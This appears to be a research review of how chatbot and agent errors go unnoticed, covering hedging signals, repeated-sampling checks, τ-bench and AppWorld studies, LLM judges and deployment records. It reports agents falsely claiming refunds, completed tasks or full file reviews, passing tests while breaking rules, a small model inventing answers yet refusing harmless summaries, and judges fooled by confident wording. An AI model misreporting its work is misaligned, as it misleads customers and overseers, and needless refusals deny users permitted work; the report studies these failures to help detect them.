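The wording of a model's wrong answer gives a customer almost no warning. People catch large errors more easily than small ones, and search results help them with both. A company can also have its bot answer the same question several times and withhold any answer that varies. In an audit of a small Apple model, this removed about nine errors in ten, but it also withheld nearly half of the correct answers. This check can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

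### Measuring a warning signal

A program can give each answer a suspicion score, such as the number of hedging words in it. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get lower suspicion scores than correct ones.

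For example, if two wrong answers score 3 and 1 and two correct ones score 2 and 0, there are four ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one. The wrong answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are. This makes it useful for comparing signals, but it also means AUROC can't show how many good answers a company would lose by acting on a signal.

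### What the wording gives away

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the language model that Apple offers to app developers. It has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device, typically with no server checking its output. They collected 3,019 short answers in which the model stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and 858 were correct and 2,161 were wrong.

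They then measured 15 features that a user could see in a single answer, including its length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. A classifier trained on these features distinguished wrong answers from correct ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55 (chance is 0.5). Stated confidence alone did not help. On factual questions, it averaged 98.8 out of 100 and had an AUROC of 0.47.

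Pandey and colleagues slightly overstate the classifier's result when they call it equivalent to chance. Their test shows that the AUROC is below 0.60, the lowest value they considered useful, but its confidence interval (0.525 to 0.571) is just above the chance level of 0.5. They also report that errors from Apple's model are harder to spot than those from three similar-sized models, but in their figures, errors from Google's Gemma are marginally harder to spot, with an AUROC of 0.54. The other two models score 0.59 and 0.64.

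The 15 features also don't capture the answer's meaning. A user who knows the subject may recognise a wrong answer that counting words would not flag, but Pandey and colleagues did not run a test with users.

Apple's 3-billion-parameter model confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 questions built on a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. Yet it refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, and Apple's more permissive setting made no real difference. Anyone who judged the model by its refusals would wrongly think it cautious. The three other models made up answers to between 7% and 26% of the same false-premise questions and refused none of the summaries, though they ran on a hosted service, which may explain part of the gap. These results don't show how frontier models behave, and Apple's model may not even be typical of small models.

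The wording of larger models' answers doesn't reliably reveal errors either. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models, with roughly 27 to 120 billion parameters, on 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and a version without its key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" with no chief named. About a third of the responses to the incomplete questions were requests for clarification. The rest were answers, and 52% of those were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

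Of all the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". This somewhat overstates the problem, because the researchers grouped weaker hedges such as "likely" with plain statements. The models did hedge more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%). As a yes-or-no signal, hedging therefore has an AUROC of

0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111)/2 = 0.57,

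and the researchers' three-level scale gives 0.56. A user who rejected every hedged answer would avoid only a quarter of the errors, and 40% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

Hedging didn't reliably identify guesses either. The models hedged in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned an assumption or a missing detail. The models might have hedged more under other conditions, since the system prompt asked for concise answers and reasoning was off or at its lowest setting.

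### How well people catch errors

People can judge an answer by what they know as well as by its wording, but Zhou and colleagues' participants still accepted many wrong answers from older models. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether web search results would help people judge answers. They had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write true, slightly wrong and badly wrong answers to 54 general questions. Then 560 US adults each rated the accuracy of nine answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

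| Average accuracy rating | True | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results shown with the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant runs the search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Participants who saw no search results rated slightly wrong answers only a third of a point lower than correct ones, and gave even badly wrong answers an average rating at the midpoint of the scale. Participants who saw search results rated wrong answers lower, but slightly wrong ones still scored above the midpoint, even though about nine in ten sets of results included a correct answer. These participants also thought less of the model overall, which gives companies a reason not to show search results.

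Customers probably notice fewer errors than these participants did. Nahar and colleagues asked people to judge accuracy, whereas a customer who has left her card in a taxi is focused on getting it back. She also can't search the web for a rule that her bank hasn't published.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that little research directly examines companies' own chatbots. In the related studies it reviews, people relied less on wrong answers when the system cited sources. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that the system can make mistakes are easy to add but did little. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, though few studies have tried it.

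Experts miss errors too if nothing prompts them to look. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), scholars who reviewed answers to research questions rarely noticed false citation details. One noticed them by chance, because they involved the scholar's own name. When the reviewers used a checklist of error types, they often found invented content.

Surveys can't show how many errors users miss. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the people who had come across invented content said they recognized it by its poor quality, but they could only describe the errors they had noticed.

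### Asking the same question several times

Sceptics are right that a single answer reveals little, but a company doesn't have to rely on one answer. Self-consistency compares several:

1. The software sends the same message to the model, say, five times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
2. It reduces each answer to its main claim, so that "a week" and "seven days" count as the same.
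3. It counts how many answers share the most common claim.
4. If the count reaches a threshold, the customer gets that answer. Otherwise, the bot says it doesn't know or hands the case to an employee.

The method works because a model's guesses tend to vary more between samples than answers it has learned. Suppose the threshold is four matching answers out of five. If the model gives the correct answer 90% of the time, at least four samples will agree on it about 92% of the time (5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵). If the model is guessing among ten equally likely answers, at least four will match about 0.5% of the time.

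Pandey and colleagues tried this on Apple's model with five samples per question, after choosing the threshold on separate questions. Confident made-up answers to false-premise questions fell from 75% to 3%, or from 57 to 2 out of 76 questions. Those 76 are apparently the questions left after tuning, which would explain why the starting rate differs from the 69% found on the full 110. Since the model should never answer a false-premise question as asked, this test can't show how often the method withholds correct answers.

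The cost appears in the results for 103 ordinary factual questions. Selective accuracy, the share of the given answers that are correct, rose from 43% to 83%. Coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, fell to 28%. The published percentages imply these counts:

| 103 factual questions | One answer | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44 | 24 |
| Declined | 0 | 74 |
| Wrong | 59 | 5 |
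| Hidden share of failures | 100% | 6% |

The check removed 54 errors and 20 correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns nothing, the check raises the total score when a wrong answer loses more than 20/54, or about 0.37 points. It also makes nearly all of the failures visible again. But the bot now answers 72% of the questions with a fallback, and frequent fallbacks were the main complaint about older chatbots. With only 29 answers given, the 83% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 92%.

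### Trading coverage for fewer errors

As with a classifier, a designer can choose a different balance by moving the threshold. The share of all questions that end in a wrong answer is

coverage × (1 − selective accuracy),

which here is 28.2% × 17.2%, or about 4.9%. Lowering the threshold would raise coverage and probably this share too.

The right balance also depends on how often the bot is already correct. On the factual questions, the check withheld about 92% of the wrong answers and 45% of the correct ones. If it did the same for a bot that answers 950 of 1,000 requests correctly, it would withhold 46 wrong answers and about 430 correct ones. A better model's correct answers would probably agree with each other more often across samples, so the loss should be smaller. But five samples take about five times as much computation, so a company might want to use the check only where errors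 have serious consequences.

Pandey and colleagues found that repeated sampling distinguished errors from correct answers better than any single-answer signal they tested. Its AUROC was 0.75 on trivia questions and 0.79 on maths problems, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 for the best single-answer signals. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two other small models and found that comparing the words in different samples worked about as well as more elaborate checks. That result is shaky because each model answered at most 12 of the 200 questions correctly.

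Apple's interface also hides the probability the model assigns to each word it writes, which some other models provide. In *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025), the average of these probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.84 across six older models, on questions with very short answers, such as the name of a film's director. A developer with access to these probabilities might get a useful warning without generating extra samples.

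### Errors that recur in every sample

If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, that answer passes the four-out-of-five test 92% of the time, as often as a correct answer given at the same rate. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors by generating 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first answer.

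Semantic entropy, one of the checks tested, measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which stayed the same. It can fall below 0.5, the chance level, because correct answers sometimes vary while self-consistent errors never do.

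Larger models don't seem to solve the problem of self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked. Tan and colleagues compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that these errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with size, while errors that varied between answers became much rarer. Asking a question several times and comparing the answers would therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors. The study didn't test frontier models, so the trend may not continue.

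Repeated errors are very common under a looser definition. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) took three samples per question and counted an error as repeated if at least two samples gave the same wrong answer. By this measure, 59–77% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors and 62–67% of Llama 3.1 8B's were repeated. In one example, a model answered three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball.

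Disagreement between samples was close to useless for detecting these errors. Darshan and colleagues point out that this is partly true by definition, because they had sorted the errors by agreement. But even with measures of variation that weren't used in the sorting, repeated errors were still harder to detect.

This is consistent with the Apple audit, where only 5 of 59 errors passed the check. That check withheld 72% of answers, so it must have been much stricter than requiring two matching answers out of three, which is a weak requirement.

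A second model can catch some of the errors that the first one repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer. Adding this to a similar classifier for the first model raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

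A second model is less help when the fault lies in the company's documents, because both models may read the same outdated article.

### Are errors on rare requests harder to detect?

No published study seems to report AUROC separately for common and rare requests. *HalluScan* (2026) reports it by subject area, and Sadi and colleagues compare specialist and general questions only by error rate. Studies of confidence provide some indirect evidence, but their results are mixed.

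An older comparison, *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024), suggests that errors on rare questions may be easier to detect. On less common questions, two early OpenAI models assigned much lower probabilities to their answers, and these probabilities matched their accuracy more closely. The confidence they stated in words remained too high, so a user wouldn't have seen the difference. The closer match also doesn't prove that the probabilities could pick out errors, because a model's average confidence can match its average accuracy even if it assigns the same probability to right and wrong answers.

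Ni and colleagues' results suggest that some errors on rare facts are especially hard to detect. When the six models didn't know a fact, they often gave a better-known alternative, such as a more famous director or the film's producer. On questions about films and songs, they were generally more confident in a wrong answer if it often appeared alongside the subject of the question. This is a correlation, and the researchers used Wikipedia to estimate what the models had seen in training. Errors based on common misconceptions can also be hard to detect. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on questions that people often get wrong, because models confidently repeat the popular mistake.

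Whether comparing repeated answers reveals an error may depend less on how rare the request is than on whether a familiar wrong answer is available. A model that has to invent a customer's reference number will probably produce a different one each time. But the check could miss an error about a card lost in a taxi. If most banks cancel a lost card immediately and the customer's bank freezes it first, a model that can't find the bank's article may recommend cancelling in all five samples.

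## What happens when the system takes actions as well as answering?

An agent that can issue refunds can also report a refund it never issued. This is a false success, an agent's claim to have completed a task when the records show that it did not. In a study of simulated customer service, about a third of agents' failures looked like false successes, and language models that read the transcripts were poor at spotting them. A company can find a missing refund by checking its database, but that won't reveal an agent that reached the right result by breaking the rules or misinforming the customer.

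### Checking a claim against a database

Suppose an airline's agent tells a customer that it has changed her reservation and refunded $686 to her card, but the airline's database has no record of the refund. Nothing in the conversation looks wrong, so she may not complain for weeks.

Researchers can study such errors in simulations, where they control the database. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to read and change the records of an invented shop or airline. Each customer's instructions are written so that only one final state of the database is correct.

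In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes only if it returns the bottle, refunds the right credit card, makes no other change to the database, and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. The rest of its wording doesn't affect whether it passes.

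*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for her phone's airplane mode. The benchmark then tests conditions such as whether the phone has service. AppWorld, another benchmark, gives coding agents tasks in nine everyday apps and, according to *ProST* (2025), checks the final database against conditions that people wrote for each task. Since these checks mostly ignore how the agent describes its work, researchers can compare the description with the result.

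### How often agents claim a success they did not achieve

In the single-author workshop paper *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight models from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. The agents failed 1,730 of them. Advani sorted these failures by checking the agent's closing message against two lists of phrases. One covers claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set". The other covers admissions, handovers and open questions, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". A message that matched only the first list counted as a false success, and one that matched only the second counted as an honest failure. Advani called the rest ambiguous.

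| | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 (36%) | 753 (44%) | 361 (21%) |

Advani compared the phrase lists with human labels on 200 failures, half from each of the two main groups, and they agreed on 91.5%. But the lists don't check whether the announced action took place. An agent that refunds the wrong order and announces the refund would count as a false success, just like one that announces a refund it never made. Both errors are undeclared, so the hidden share is the same either way, but we can't tell from the 616 cases how many of the announced refunds never happened.

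The system hid 36% of its failures from customers if none of the ambiguous ones misled them, and 56% if all of them did. A much smaller share of its success claims was probably false. For airline customers, that share was about 11%, assuming every successful run also ended with a claim of completion.

False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, about 30–35% of those of the two Claude models, and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. These figures don't show which model misled the most customers, because a model that rarely fails will produce few false successes even if they are a large share of its failures. Qwen's result does suggest that reasoning before answering doesn't protect against false successes. In the runs that Advani inspected, the model reasoned that the request should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

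The AppWorld figure is higher, at 75.8%, but it applies to a narrow set of runs. AppWorld agents can write "success" or "fail" in a status field when they finish, so Advani didn't need phrase lists. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail", along with runs that stopped without writing a status. Agents reported success in 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs. The models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA 3, are also old now.

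The false-success share depends heavily on which runs are counted. In the two designs that Advani kept, another 1,042 runs stopped without a status. Counting them all as failures lowers the share from 76% to 49%. For users, though, the result is worse than it appears from the 76% share. Judging by the published counts, these agents reported "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were false.

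### Easy tasks and hidden failures

On AppWorld, agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks, 76.0% on medium tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. This suggests that hidden failures are not limited to hard or rare cases. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success averaged 23 calls to the apps, while those that admitted failure averaged 37. The agents that claimed success seem to have stopped too soon, perhaps because the tasks looked simple.

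These are shares of failures, however, and agents usually fail more often on hard tasks. If they failed 20% of the easiest tasks and 60% of the hardest, false successes would occur in about 18% of the easiest and 42% of the hardest. Difficulty also isn't the same as rarity, since a common request can take many steps and a rare one can take only one. Even so, a company that looked for false successes only among rare requests would probably miss many.

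### Newer models

The problem persists in newer models, though the evidence comes from other kinds of work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs and didn't mention the gap in 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. It admitted the gap in the other 152.

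The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

Claude Opus 5 misled least often, in 59% of its incomplete reviews. The three versions of GPT-5.6 misled in 94% of theirs, although their predecessor GPT-5.2 had the lowest share of false successes in Advani's study. The two studies count different things, but the contrast suggests that a model's rate on one task may not hold on another. Smyth and colleagues designed their scenarios to demand thorough reading because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates shouldn't be applied to a bot that handles refunds.

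False claims of success were less common on simulated robot tasks. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), an agent labelled Astra claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, which was three of only 20. Claude Opus did so in 34.2% of its failed attempts in one set-up and 26.8% in another.

These errors are mostly false claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with records of what the agents had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. On this evidence, a company can generally believe an agent that reports failure and should focus its checks on reports of success.

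### Why language-model judges miss false successes

Many companies test agents by having a second language model, called a judge, read each transcript and decide whether the agent did the job. Advani tried five judges with five kinds of instruction on τ²-bench runs. The best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.64 only when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and scored 0.58 with the message left in. Giving Sonnet the benchmark's full task description and the expected actions didn't help much, with a score of 0.63.

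Advani attributes this to judges treating confident language as evidence of completion. Judges rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes, although all of the runs had failed. An agent that admits a problem therefore looks worse to such a judge than one that hides it, and a company that uses the judge's scores to choose between agents could end up selecting for false success.

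The paper also reports an AUROC of at most 0.54 for judges on AppWorld, but this low score means little because every run in that test had failed. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have said no each time and scored 0.5.

People who read only the conversation do no better. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 τ²-bench conversations. The raters found 40 satisfying, but the agent had failed the customer's task in 23 of these (57.5%). The failure rate across all 150 was 57.3%, so a satisfying conversation was no sign that the agent had completed the task.

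Newer judges did better when Bodhwani and colleagues gave them the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and told them to put policy and task resolution first. They reached an AUROC of 0.73. Of the conversations they accepted, 20% had still failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. This partly answers Advani's pessimism, but the test was probably easier because it included failures that the agent had admitted, which judges recognise more readily.

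### Why a word counter did better

Advani also trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in each run. The classifiers flagged the 10% of runs that looked most suspicious. These included 72% of the false successes, but half of the flags were false alarms. If a company had 10,000 runs, about 700 of them false successes, its staff would read the 1,000 flagged transcripts, find about 500 false successes and miss about 200.

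A classifier can do better than a much larger language model here because it learns from labelled examples which patterns go with failure. The judges had no such examples and relied on how finished the conversation sounded. The classifier might only be spotting the phrases that define a false success, which a real success needn't contain. To test this, Advani trained it without the closing messages, and its AUROC fell only from 0.934 to 0.924.

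The paper says the best judge found only 13% of false successes at the same 10% flag rate, but this comparison with the classifier isn't fair. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and nearly half of the judge's. At that rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find little more than a fifth of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still scores higher on it, with 0.83 to the judge's 0.64.

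The 72% probably overstates the classifier's performance too. It is roughly what an AUROC of 0.94 would give, which the classifier reached when its training data included other runs of the same tasks. On tasks absent from its training data, its AUROC was 0.83, which corresponds to finding a little under half of the false successes if the suspicion scores of false and real successes each follow a bell curve.

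The classifiers' AUROC fell further, to about 0.7, when Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse. The simplest classifier's AUROC rose to 0.83 after training on 100 examples of false success and 100 of honest failure from the new domain. Because the classifiers depend on the vocabulary of a particular business, they may also do badly on rare requests, whose words rarely appear in the training data. Advani doesn't break down the results by how common each request is.

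### When the right result hides a violation

An agent can leave the database correct even though it misled the customer along the way, as Yao and colleagues warned when they introduced τ-bench. For example, the agent might break the shop's rules by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass the test.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how common such cases are. They ran three models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 check whether the agent in each run followed the company's rules, described them correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered her questions.

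| Share of runs | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: passed the benchmark | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail: passed with no violation | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline: passed the benchmark | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline: passed with no violation | 44% | 30% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes involved a violation, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral passed more often than Kimi, but Kimi more often passed without a violation, so which ranks higher depends on whether violations count.

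In one run, Kimi moved a customer to the right flight but told him that one leg left at 5 p.m., when the record listed 11 p.m. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred her to an employee with a note that she was a Gold member, which the employee would have had little reason to doubt. GPT-5 passed because the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged. Checking only the database's final state would miss both errors.

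Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that passed but that the judge flagged, and confirmed violations in about 94–95% of them. The flags were therefore mostly right, but this check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. The totals also treat all violations alike, although not all are undeclared errors that hurt a customer. For example, a needless transfer to an employee counts as much as an invented price.

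### How far a record check can go

The sceptics' claim that language models hide their failures is weaker for actions than for answers, because actions leave records. A bank can check its payment records to see whether its bot issued a refund, but no entry in its systems will show that the bot misstated the rule on lost cards.

The simplest safeguard is to check each claim before the customer sees it. When the agent drafts a message about a $686 refund, the software around it would look for a refund of that amount on that booking. If it found none, it would hold the message back and prompt the agent to try again or pass the case to an employee. The company could also have ordinary software, rather than the agent, generate all confirmations from the record. This fits Nichol's advice to keep the business logic inflexible.

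Some evidence for checks of this kind comes from computer-aided design. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents that built a part in a single attempt produced 22 silent failures in 156 attempts. A silent failure was a valid part that the agent declared finished but that failed at least one requirement. In two other set-ups, the count fell to 5 and 4. The paper attributes the drop to enforced verification when an agent claims to be finished, not to repeated attempts.

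Such a check can establish that a refund exists, but not that the customer should have received it or that it was for the right order. To catch those errors, the software has to compare the result with the correct final state. Benchmark designers write that state down for each task in advance, but a company can't do this for a request that nobody foresaw. Record checks are therefore likely to be weakest on rare requests, where they can confirm that the agent did what it said it did but not that it chose the right action.

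Even benchmark designers sometimes misidentify the correct state. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which the customer asks for the total cost of her remaining flights. They cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708, but it failed because the answer key required 1628. Cao and colleagues found a task in which the agent would have failed for booking a new flight that the airline's rules allowed and the customer had confirmed. Some of the failures in Advani's count may come from errors of this kind.

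Customers may be able to do some of the checking themselves. In the telecom domain, only 15 of 442 failures (3%) were false successes, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail domains. The simulated telecom customer can look at her phone and see whether it has a signal, so she would soon notice if the agent falsely claimed to have fixed it. But this is only one domain, and it differs from the others in its tasks and in how the benchmark decides success. Advani treats the result as a hypothesis to test in other domains.

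If the hypothesis is right, false successes should be rarer, or at least short-lived, where customers can check the result themselves. The customer who left her card in a taxi could open her banking app and see immediately whether the card is frozen, but she might not notice a missing refund until her next statement.

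## What do records from deployed systems show?

Records from deployed systems show that both older chatbots and language models make many errors without admitting them, but the records don't settle whether the change to language models has made such errors more common. In 2019, one company's intent-based bot gave wrong replies about twice as often as it admitted failure. The most informative records of deployed language models come from support staff who used one as an assistant, and from a personal assistant whose owner studied its failures. Neither source shows what share of errors goes unadmitted when a bot talks to customers.

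### What older bots got wrong

BMO's chatbot had about 760,000 users and 1.08 million sessions in its first year. The designer who led the work on its accuracy writes in an article for UX Content Collective that the bot misclassified more than half of its conversations. That is at least 540,000 sessions, but the designer doesn't separate visible failures from hidden ones. The total seems to include visible failures in which the bot identified the right intent but withheld the answer because its confidence score was too low. The designer also suggests that nearly half of customers got the fallback response, so a large part of the problem was probably visible.

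Some of the failures came from ordinary wording. The bot treated "freeze", "lock" and "cancel" as different requests, although the designer saw them as one intent. Merging them would be a mistake for the customer who left her card in a taxi, because her bank freezes a lost card first and cancels it later.

A count of fallbacks leaves out requests the bot labelled wrongly, so somebody has to read the conversations to find them. Analysts did this at a financial company whose bot recognised several thousand intents. They judged the bot's reply to the first request in each of 678 conversations, sampled at random from one week in November 2019.

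| First reply | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Relevant | 66% |
| Wrong reply | 23% |
| No answer, though the bot had a relevant one | 6% |
| Out-of-scope request | 5% |

If the last two rows count as declared failures, 23 of this older bot's 34 failures in real use (about 68%) were hidden. That is close to the 71% implied for the word-count classifier in Rodrigues and Vas's test.

But customers noticed many of these errors even though the system didn't declare them. Those who got an irrelevant reply often rephrased the request and tried again. The analysts also had to guess from the messages what each customer wanted, which is hard when someone leaves in the middle of a conversation.

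A second financial company changed its bot to say when its confidence was low and suggest several kinds of help. Analysts compared 700 conversations from the week before the change with 700 from the week after. Wrong replies fell from 28% to 14%, but the share of conversations in which customers received help and probably used it barely changed, from 30% to 29%. About half of the bot's undeclared errors had become admissions of uncertainty. BMO's designer made a similar change and had the fallback offer the closest matching options.

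Rare requests are hard to measure in the same 1,400 conversations because the bot predicted more than 400 different intents, and only 18 of them came up often enough for separate analysis. Five of those 18 still had wrong-reply rates above 30% after the change, so the bot's problems weren't confined to rare requests.

The bot's performance also varied with wording. Customers who wrote to it as they might to a person, with greetings and phrases such as "can you help me", got a relevant first reply 52% of the time, compared with 67% for everyone else. This supports the optimists' view that older bots coped badly with natural language. But chatty messages were not rare, as they opened 28% of the conversations.

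### Why "contained" and "resolved" can include wrong answers

Reading conversations is slow, so companies often rely on measures that software can calculate. One is the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a handover to an employee. BMO wanted to keep customers away from its contact centre, so its fallback offered no way to reach a person unless the customer asked about contacting a branch. A customer who repeatedly failed to get help and gave up would count as contained.

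Suppose that a bot hands over every declared failure and nothing else. Its containment rate is then

1 − d = c + u,

where c, d and u are the shares of correct outcomes, declared failures and undeclared errors. Of the two invented bots described earlier, the old one would contain 55% of rare requests and get 40% right, and the new one would contain 95% and get 80% right. A bot that answered everything, rightly or wrongly, would reach 100%. Containment thus rewards a confident error as much as a correct answer, as right-or-wrong benchmarks reward guessing.

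A resolution rate is usually meant to be stricter. The company might count a request as resolved if the customer doesn't return with the same problem within a set number of days. If v is the share of undeclared errors that bring the customer back in time, the measured rate is

c + u × (1 − v).

In the earlier example, customers noticed 80% of the old bot's undeclared errors within a month but only 40% of the new bot's. If everyone who noticed an error came back, the old bot's measured resolution rate would be 43% and the new one's 89%. These rates are three points too high for the old bot and nine points too high for the new one. Both bots make the same number of undeclared errors, but the measured rate is inflated more when errors are harder to notice.

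The length of the period also matters. With a three-day limit, a company would count a missing refund as resolved if the customer didn't notice it until her next card statement.

Staff can also check the answers directly. At the Dutch company in *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?* (2024), the support team gives a language model the relevant documents and instructions, then assesses its response. The replies that staff reject form a record of errors the model did not flag, which a containment rate does not show. The paper aims to replace this human feedback with automatic ratings. That would save labour, but the company's estimate of its error rate would then depend on how accurate the ratings are.

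### What experiments with support staff add

Alibaba's customer-service experiment shows how far satisfaction and resolution can diverge. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied employees who handle returns, refunds and similar problems in written chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The company gave randomly selected employees access to a language-model assistant. At the start of a chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution, which the employee could use, change or ignore.

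Employees who used the assistant finished chats faster and received better ratings from customers, but the share of customers who came back with the same issue within three days did not change significantly. A manager who looked only at the ratings could easily have concluded that the assistant was solving more problems.

The average also obscured worse results among the fifth of employees with the best ratings before the experiment. Using the assistant lowered their ratings and increased repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted how these employees handled several chats at once. They followed the assistant's suggestions less often than others did, so excessive trust in its answers is an unlikely cause.

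Because Alibaba assigned the assistant at random, this is strong evidence of how it affected staff. It is much weaker evidence about a bot that answers alone. An employee can discard a bad draft before the customer sees it, and the experiment didn't measure how many drafts were wrong.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) is more relevant to rare requests. It studies 5,172 support employees at a large business-software company that gradually introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Employees resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant. Most of this gain seems to have come from working faster, since the share of chats they resolved rose only slightly.

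The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, a finding repeated in the journal version, *Generative AI at Work* (2025). Employees had little experience of these problems, but the assistant had enough training data to help. Employees probably needed less help with common problems. When the assistant had too little training data on a topic, it sometimes made no suggestion.

This pattern could appear even if the model wasn't most accurate on moderately rare problems. Suppose employees alone solve 90% of common problems and 60% of moderately rare ones, and the assistant's suggestions are right 85% of the time for both. The assistant would help far more with the moderately rare problems, although its accuracy is the same. A bot that replaced the employees would be right 85% of the time on both, because customers would see only its own answers.

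The assistant's lack of suggestions on very rare topics applies better to bots that answer alone, since they also need information on the topic. When the software company's assistant had no suggestion, the employee had to solve the problem without it, but a bot working alone has to say that it can't help.

None of these records compares one company's bot before and after a move from intents to a language model.

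### Eight weeks of failures in one agent system

The most detailed record of undetected errors comes from a much smaller system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that Wu built and runs, which uses language models from eight providers. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a nightly digest of notes and news, and sends the results over messaging apps.

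Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automatic indicators showed no problem. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks. A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. The failures had lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

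Wu calls one class of failure "fail-plausible", because the system turns an internal error into believable text. The clearest case involved the nightly digest:

1. An unusual character in a web page cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned an error.
2. A badly placed logging command saved the error message among the day's findings.
3. A language model received these findings, with instructions to look for connections between them. It wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
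4. The system sent the analysis to the user as a normal digest.

There was no such crisis in the source material. The most important repair was to send the log messages somewhere else, so that the model never received them.

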